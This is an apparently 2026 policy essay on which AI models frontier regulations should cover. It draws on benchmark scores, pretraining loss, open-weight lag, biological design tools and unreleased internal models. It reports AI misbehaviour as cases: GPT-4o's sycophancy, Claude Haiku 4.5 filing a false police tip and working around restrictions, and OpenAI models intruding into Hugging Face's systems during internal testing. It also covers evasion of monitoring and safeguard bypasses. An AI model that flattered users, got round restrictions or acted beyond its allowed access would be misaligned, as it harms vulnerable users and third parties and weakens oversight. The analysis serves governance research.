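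Uncertainty in the scores limits how precisely the twelve-month rule can be applied. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, released on 18 November 2025, a score of about 154. A year later, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. If Gemini 3 Pro sets the bar, all three are well above it. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, nearly seven points, and these figures suggest that the top score rose by about 12 points in the year. The range is therefore equivalent to about seven months of progress, and nobody could be sure whether a new model scoring 156 was above or below the bar.

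A model that is eleven months behind the leader today also trails it by much more in capability than it would have in 2023. Epoch found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170, while Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. Another composite test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields that include biology, cybersecurity and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on that test but called it bad at software engineering. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field.

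A general index can therefore miss models that matter for safety. A regulator could apply the one-year comparison separately to biology, cybersecurity and any other field of concern, and cover a model that beats last year's best in any of them. This would take more testing, but developers already make similar comparisons. The Forum gives the example of checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one previously judged safe enough to release.

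### Pretraining loss as a measure of the frontier

Pretraining loss is the prediction error in the scaling laws, measured on text that the model has not seen before. For each token, the software records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability given to token i. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Researchers also express the result as perplexity, which is e^L. In this example it is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

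In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures that Cotra and Denain analysed. He proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. Pachocki and Kaplan were mainly interested in pacing AI development, but a measure that can set a limit on the most advanced models can also be used to identify them.

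Loss is useful for this comparison because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan notes that it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also reflects gains in efficiency, which a count of operations misses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

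Kaplan nevertheless gave three reasons why loss alone is not enough. His main evidence concerns reinforcement learning, whose effects loss does not measure. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss between 0.902 and 0.904. But they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

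OpenAI's curve has the same weakness over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Regulators applying a one-year rule based on loss during those three years would have seen almost no difference between the newest model and one from 2023.

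Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily game the measure by changing its training in ways that raise the loss without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a company building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict badly wherever the test text contained a Z, so its loss would be high, but it would be almost as useful as one that did use the letter.

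The third reason was that a limit on loss could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The same objection applies to a definition based on loss, because if a low loss brought heavier duties, companies would have a reason to improve their models through reinforcement learning instead.

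Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Pachocki acknowledged this, and Mowshowitz explains that the score depends on how a company splits text into tokens and what data it trains on, both of which differ between companies. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own private codebase, so outsiders can't repeat the test on a competitor's model. The two published curves therefore don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead. To find out, the companies would need a shared set of test text that none of them had trained on, a score that didn't depend on how they split text into tokens, and probably an independent body to run the test.

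Until then, loss works best as an early warning within one company. A sharp fall in loss from one model to the next is a good reason to prepare thorough testing before reinforcement learning starts, but testing shouldn't be skipped just because loss barely changes. Kaplan would also track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two measures would identify models that are worrying for a specific reason, whatever their rank.

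### Relative lines and fixed lines

Both one-year rules set relative lines, which move as the best models improve. A fixed line depends on whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. In an invented example, Model X is the best in the world when it comes out in January 2027, scoring 70 on a general index. It also breaks into a simulated company network in 8 out of 10 attempts, above the fixed line of 5 out of 10.

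| Date | Best score among models widely deployed for a year | X's score | Twelve-month rule | X's successful attacks | Fixed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 60 | 70 | Covered | 8 of 10 | Covered |
| September 2027 | 67 | 70 | Covered | 8 of 10 | Covered |
| March 2028 | 73 | 70 | Not covered | 8 of 10 | Covered |

By March 2028, a competitor's model with a score of 73 has been in wide use for a year, so X is no longer a frontier model. It can still break into the network just as often. Suppose a smaller company then releases Model Y, which scores 71 and also succeeds in 8 out of 10 attacks. The relative line exempts Y from its first day, even though Y is new and as dangerous as X was when X was the best model. Exempting both models is reasonable if the owners of real networks have fixed the weaknesses that X exploited, but the twelve-month rule doesn't require anyone to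 check whether they have.

The Forum's report describes how developers apply a fixed threshold to biological weapons. Experts identify a bottleneck, such as the laboratory skill that most would-be attackers lack, and the developer tests whether the model removes it. If a beginner using the model still performs well below expert level, the developer can take that as evidence that the bottleneck remains. In a more realistic test, some beginners attempt a safe version of the main steps with the model's help and others without it, and the developer compares their success rates. According to the report, these studies are probably too expensive for developers to run for every model.

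A model that fails the test may pass it later, since better tools can add to its abilities. Attackers could also combine two models that each fail alone, one good at ideas and the other at practical details. And the experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck, in which case a model that fails the test could still help an attacker in some other way.

The number of models above a fixed line also keeps growing. If most new models could break into the simulated network by 2030, an institute with a small staff could not closely examine every model above the line. A relative line keeps the list shorter because models drop off the bottom as new ones are added at the top.

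The better argument for a relative line is that nobody has to foresee the danger. A fixed line for cyberattacks does not cover a new ability in biology, and experts can only write tests for abilities they have thought of. According to the Forum's report, many developers will carry out a full assessment after a set amount of improvement or a set period of time, even if a model seems far from any known danger.

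### A test that only the newest models passed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the best recent evidence for examining the newest models first. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest cyber test in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from earlier in the year, never solved it. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

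GPT-6 Astra scores only four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's general index, which is about four months of progress at the past year's pace. An examiner who had tested Sol thoroughly and relied on that small difference to treat Astra as a slightly better version would have been badly wrong about this test, on which Sol never succeeded and Astra always did. The Forum's report allows developers to skip deeper testing for a modest improvement when a model seems far from a dangerous threshold. This result suggests keeping that allowance narrow, at least in cybersecurity, because a general score may not show how close a model is to the threshold.

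The result shows that an institute with time to examine only one of these OpenAI models would learn more from Astra than from Sol. It does not show that older models are harmless. Claude Mythos Preview had already completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in April, and many real networks are weakly defended.

### How well anyone can measure "best"

A model can top an index and still fall short in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index.

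*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how models performed on Epoch's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which required them to gather context and use tools. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues add that ordinary benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. Epoch's tasks reflect one organisation's needs, so another employer might have got different results. Under a one-year rule, inflated scores for the leading models are harmless because the rule covers those models anyway, but near the bottom of the range, training for the tests could decide whether the rule covers a model at all.

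METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks hard enough for the latest models. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this shortage had made METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

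The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. At that pace, the range covers more than 14 months of progress, so METR's estimate alone could not have placed the model within a one-year margin. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more reliable than this suggests, because any error in judging a task's difficulty affects both, but it reveals little if both models can do nearly all the tasks.

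The time-horizon scale can also be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes, but rose steadily for longer tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

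METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure". Software can check whether a program works but cannot easily check whether a research plan is good, so evaluators need experts to grade the answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A model can therefore be far better than last year's best at coding but only slightly better, or no better, at work that requires judgement.

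A capability rule should specify what happens when measurements are inconclusive. The Forum's report says that developers may err on the side of including models for further assessment, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. A regulator could similarly presume that a new model is covered unless it is clearly below last year's best in every field of concern. This would cover some models that are actually behind, but the alternative is to exempt models because the tests are too easy to tell them apart.

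## Checking for older, smaller and specialised systems

Under a one-year margin, a model stops counting as frontier once better ones have been in use for long enough, and a compute threshold never covers a model trained with little compute. Tests of size and newness therefore tend to leave out older or smaller models in wide use, open-weight models that trail the leaders, and specialised models, especially those trained on biological data. But the harm a system does also depends on how many people use it, what they use it for, and whether anyone can withdraw it.

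### Older and smaller models in wide use

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and later made it the default model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 the company updated it, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI reported the following week that the updated model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

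The cause was in post-training, where OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal made the model more agreeable. It also weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

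None of this required unusual ability. When the update came out, OpenAI was already selling o3, which scores 147 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 129 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The number of users matters more here than the score. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. A fault affecting one in a thousand of them would reach about 1,200 people every week, though the estimate doesn't measure how many a chatbot harmed.

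People also kept using GPT-4o long after better models appeared. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users protested. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said 0.1 per cent of users still used it each day. If ChatGPT still had about 800 million users, that was about 800,000 people. By then GPT-4o was well outside a one-year margin, since o3-mini, released in January 2025, scores 142.

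In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more suits followed in November, four over deaths by suicide and three over delusions or breakdowns. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short to release GPT-4o sooner, despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic. It is hard to establish what a chatbot contributed to any one death.

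OpenAI tested GPT-4o as a frontier model. It was among the best models in the world when it came out, and the company assessed its ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, to persuade people, and to act autonomously. Widening the definition of frontier AI would not have been enough to catch the problem, because those tests were designed to find something else. OpenAI lacked a test of how the model treated people, repeated after each update for as long as anyone used it.

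**Claude Haiku 4.5**, from October 2025, is a newer but small model. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) places it in the company's "small, fast" class and recommends it for coding and computer use. In July 2026, the model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with others in which Claude models acted on real websites during the company's tests and internal work. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

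The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

Filling in a web form takes very little skill. The incident depended on a model having live internet access and on nobody noticing what it did there. A company can easily give a cheap, fast model the same access. If the tip had been convincing, detectives might have spent time investigating an innocent person.

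Haiku 4.5 received far more scrutiny than its size would suggest. Before releasing it, Anthropic tested its safeguards, its behaviour when working autonomously, its tendency to cheat on tests and its potential to help people make weapons. But Anthropic (2025) found that Haiku 4.5 did not meet the conditions for inclusion in its pilot risk report, which was based mainly on Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 had been Anthropic's largest model only five months before Haiku 4.5 came out. Both models score 143 on Epoch's index, but a similar general score was not enough to extend the report's findings to Haiku 4.5.

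Under the Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month rule, Haiku 4.5 would have counted as a frontier model at its release. By July 2026 it probably would no longer have counted, because o3 had been in wide use for over a year.

### Open-weight models and how far they trail

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model or stop users from removing its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other controls that a company can no longer apply to every copy: monitoring use, screening requests with a separate filter, and banning users. Testers therefore have to find an open-weight model's dangerous abilities before its release, whereas the developer of a closed model can restrict access the same day that testers find one.

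The most recent estimate of the gap between open and closed models dates from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each major open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Kimi's weights were released on 4 November. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

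Epoch AI used a different method for its May 2026 estimate. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated its index many times on resampled benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months by this test, and six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher central score.

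To test cyber abilities, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. On the networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it comes from fewer tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of Epoch's index.

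| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average from January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average from January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months (2 at release) |

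The general estimates of the gap are probably too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be nearly six months behind. Closed developers also keep some of their best models private, which hides part of the gap. However, private tests may overstate the gap for Chinese models, because they often run on other companies' servers, and a poorly hosted copy may score below the original.

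Even the largest figure in the table is well under a year, so a one-year margin covers the leading open-weight models when they come out. A rule limited to models that match the very best misses them, and a compute threshold can too. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released between December 2025 and January 2026, each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train. That is about half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148, slightly more than OpenAI's o3 had nine months earlier.

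One weakness of the one-year margin is that a model can leave the frontier category at about the time that people can run an equally capable one at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. It warned that its July result could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the sharp gains in hacking ability seen in closed models that April. A few months is not long for organisations that are slow to update their software. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers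 had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Barry estimated that the model was half a year behind the frontier.

A weaker model can also be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Users can bypass closed models' safeguards too. Another nonprofit found hundreds of general-purpose ways to do so in models from xAI and Google, though the companies can at least fix those models.

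Releasing a model's weights has benefits. People can run an open-weight model privately and keep a version that no company can change or discontinue, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A regulator who wants to keep these benefits has more reason to require testing before release than to discourage release in general.

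Governments do test the best open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and found that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model when it was released, though it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and the UK's AISI also tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot released its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But these tests don't impose duties on developers. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework did not cover open-source models as of August.

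### Biological design tools and the 10^23 threshold

A biological design tool is a model that predicts or designs biological molecules, such as proteins. It learns mainly from data like DNA sequences and protein structures rather than text. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, notes that such tools could speed up drug and vaccine development, and that people could also use them to develop new pathogens or get round existing countermeasures. The same ability can serve both purposes. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, give the example of a model that designs antibodies to bind to a flu virus. Someone could use that ability to make a virus bind better to human cells.

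Executive Order 14110 gave these models their own threshold of 10^23 operations because they are usually much smaller than language models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, is one of the largest. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the usual formula gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

Evo 2's training compute was 22 times the order's threshold for biological models, but President Trump had revoked the order a month before Evo 2 came out. The compute was less than a quarter of the European threshold and about a forty-fifth of the American one, and both of those apply only to general-purpose models.

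The lower threshold would have covered Evo 2, but compute is an even weaker guide to danger in biology than it is for language models. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. A small tool built for one dangerous task could therefore fall below 10^23 while a much larger and less useful model exceeded it. The order also applied the lower threshold only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a language model that included a large collection of genomes in its training data would have had the general threshold of 10^26.

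Surveys have found that very few biological tools have safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of 375 tools in which only 3 per cent had any, and Hanke and colleagues cite one of more than 1,100 models in which fewer than 1.5 per cent did. Most biological models pose no substantial risk and need no safeguards, so these percentages overstate the problem. More worryingly, the *International AI Safety Report* also cites a study of the highest-performing tools that rated 23 per cent of them as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source.

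Safeguards designed for chatbots don't transfer to biological models. A language model can learn to recognise and refuse a request to make a weapon, but a biological model receives a sequence and returns a prediction, with no information about what the user wants it for. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that safety has to depend mainly on controls outside the model, such as limiting who can use it, keeping dangerous sequences out of its training data and monitoring its use. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Removing viral data weakens a model at tasks involving viruses, according to Hanke and colleagues, but people can recover some of the ability by training an open-weight model further on the missing data.

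Misusing these tools is still difficult. RAND, a research organisation, finds that they generally require specialised expertise, and anyone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to make it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Researchers showed that AI-designed proteins could get past the screening software, but Hanke and colleagues report that developers updated the software and that the proteins did not work well enough in the laboratory.

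The need for expertise may not last, because general-purpose agents can now operate specialised software for their users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent and a biological tool may together have abilities that testing either one alone would miss. If so, examiners should also test the best general models with the biological tools that a capable user would have.

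Hanke and colleagues propose using expected capabilities and training data, rather than compute, to decide which biological models to review before they are built. Review would cover a model if its developer can reasonably expect it to have a dangerous capability, such as predicting how a virus could evade immunity. It would also cover a model whose training data fall into the upper four of five Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposed scale for how far a dataset could help a model learn dangerous tasks.

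This approach is more practical for biological tools than for general-purpose AI, because developers usually build a biological tool for a known purpose. EVEScape's developers, for example, built it to predict mutations that help viruses escape the immune system. A funder or university could ask about that purpose in a grant application, much as institutions already review risky laboratory work. The approach is harder to apply to a broad model such as Evo 2, although its developers could still answer the question about training data. It also relies on researchers to report honestly on their own projects, and the reviews would be voluntary at first.

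Hanke and colleagues found that, as of June 2026, no legally binding requirements or standard frameworks existed for reducing the misuse of these models. A 2024 US policy had recommended voluntary reviews of some computer models. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace that policy, but they had not published a new version by then. Specialised models like those Governor Newsom mentioned when he vetoed SB 1047 therefore still receive little formal scrutiny.

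### Which models researchers choose to test

Individual testing programmes give some idea of which models examiners choose to test. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its July comparison because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That makes sense for measuring a gap, but people learn little from it about the many weaker models they could also download.

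*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the nonprofit SecureBio, tested 52 models on whether they refused dangerous biology requests while still answering legitimate ones. A handful of highly capable closed models had the strongest safeguards. Many of the models that rarely refused were older or smaller, and open-weight models did far worse than closed ones. An old model that readily answers a dangerous question may not know enough to be much help, so a low refusal rate does not by itself show a high risk. But testing only the leading closed models would make AI systems in general seem much better protected than they are.

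Neither programme counts how much published safety research covers leading models and how much covers the rest. Such a count would be more informative if it weighted each model by its number of users, because one neglected model with millions of users matters more than a hundred that nobody runs.

### When it is reasonable to concentrate on the frontier

Defenders of narrow frontier rules can accept much of this evidence. They argue that a catastrophe is most likely where abilities are new, that few people can test for that risk, and that other laws already cover most of the remaining harms. For discrimination, the Center for Data Innovation cites rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California and changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act. These laws apply based on how people use a system, so using a small model does not exempt an employer who discriminates against applicants.

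The reply is convincing for discrimination and for the most demanding tests. A trial in which beginners attempt laboratory work with a model's help takes months and requires scarce experts. If the best general-purpose model gives the beginners little help, repeating the trial with an older, weaker model would usually waste the experts' time.

It is less convincing for a case like GPT-4o. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deaths one at a time, in separate conversations, would never meet that threshold, however many there were. Product liability law does apply, as the lawsuits show, but a court acts after the harm, and the family has to prove what caused it. Since January 2026, California has also required companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who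 express suicidal thoughts. That rule applies regardless of a model's size or newness, but it does not require anyone to test an updated model for sycophancy.

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than ordinary consumer products, which makes it harder to leave these harms to consumer law. It asks auditors to look for addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. But its one-year margin would have excluded GPT-4o from the audits while people who had grown attached to it were still using it.

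The shortage of evaluators is also a weaker excuse here, because a test for sycophancy needs no secret information or laboratory, and software can run much of it. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as an alternative basis for a threshold, and recommend a system for reporting harms after release. Such a system would direct evaluators to models that drew complaints, whatever their age, and create little work for them on the rest.

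Focusing on the strongest open-weight models works fairly well for testing, since government institutes already examine them and have usually seen similar abilities in closed models months earlier. It works badly for controlling misuse, because consumer law protects buyers from faulty products, whereas the person running a downloaded model may be the attacker, and no court order can retrieve the copies.

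The reply fails for the most dangerous biological design tools. These tools could help cause a pandemic, which frontier laws are meant to prevent, yet they are far from the frontier of general-purpose AI. Consumer law offers little protection because many of the developers are academics who give their models away. Most biological models pose no substantial risk, and a few questions about purpose and training data could exclude those before any testing, so the shortage of evaluators is less of an obstacle than it seems.

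## Including models that have not been released

The most advanced AI model at any given time is usually unavailable to the public. Developers use new models internally, mainly for programming and research, before selling them, and they never sell some of them. Scrutiny that starts at release, such as a requirement to publish test results with a new product, can therefore come after staff have been using the model for weeks or months.

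### How far ahead the internal models are

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release Model 2, although it appeared more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's top model at the time. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, or about a month's progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent.

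Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a full set of general skills. If so, a general index is a poor way to judge models a company keeps for itself, because it can miss the abilities that help build the next model. The risk report covered the period up to 15 July and came out a month later, so Model 2 was at least a month old when outsiders learned of it.

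In December, Kaplan published charts that included three more unreleased models from Anthropic. 机器之心 reports their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

| Claude model | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Released | 174.6 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | Not released | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Strongest released model in December 2026 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | Not released | 181.8 |
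| Internal model, November 2026 | Strongest model in use inside Anthropic | 186.3 |

By September, Anthropic had a model that outscored anything its customers could use in December. The November model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, a lead of between four and five months at the pace of progress Mowshowitz used for Model 2. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November. Its pretraining loss on OpenAI's own code was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic had no capability score for it.

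A rule that compares models with the best available should cover internal models but should not use them as the standard for other models. Outsiders cannot test internal models. If Anthropic's November model set the standard, public models would drop out of the frontier category sooner, even though nobody had examined them more closely. The Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month rule avoids this problem by comparing models only with those in wide use.

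Internal models can pose risks before they are released. Thieves can steal them, they can do damage while staff are testing them, and they can speed up AI research inside the company. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that developers may run internal models with fewer safeguards, especially when measuring a model's full capabilities. The case for excluding internal models is that only employees can use them, so a stranger cannot ask one for help with a weapon, and that a developer may train many experimental models that nobody uses for long.

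The risk from faster research is already a practical concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Which duties start before release

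Because California's SB 53 applies from the start of training, a model can be a frontier model under the law even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. The company's duties change when it releases the model.

| Rule | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, all frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents | From the start of training |
| SB 53, large developers | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal use | Whether or not the company releases the model |
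| SB 53, large developers | Send the state summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule the company sets |
| SB 53, all frontier developers | Publish a transparency report on a new model | At release |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Once the model is on the market |
| EU Code of Practice | Carry out lighter evaluations | During development |
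| Executive Order 14409 | Give the government access (voluntary) | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |

SB 53 does more about internal use than the other rules. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that a model will get round human oversight. The law's weak point is that it requires companies to summarise any assessments they make but sets no minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a requirement gives companies a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. They also criticise state laws that limit what officials can share about internal use, since the federal government is usually better placed to act on a threat to national security.

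In Europe, the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act begin when a company places a model on the market, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories are expected to do some evaluation before a model reaches the market. But the code is a way of meeting the Act's duties, so it is doubtful that a signatory has any obligations under it for a model it never intends to sell. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market.

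Anthropic has not disclosed how much computation it used to train Model 2. If it used more than 10^26 operations, SB 53's rules on internal use apply to the model. The European duties probably don't apply, however capable the model is. The federal framework provides for government access in the weeks before a release, and Model 2 has no release date.

### The Hugging Face incident under each law

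In July 2026, two OpenAI models gained access to Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability internally. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks to measure their full ability.

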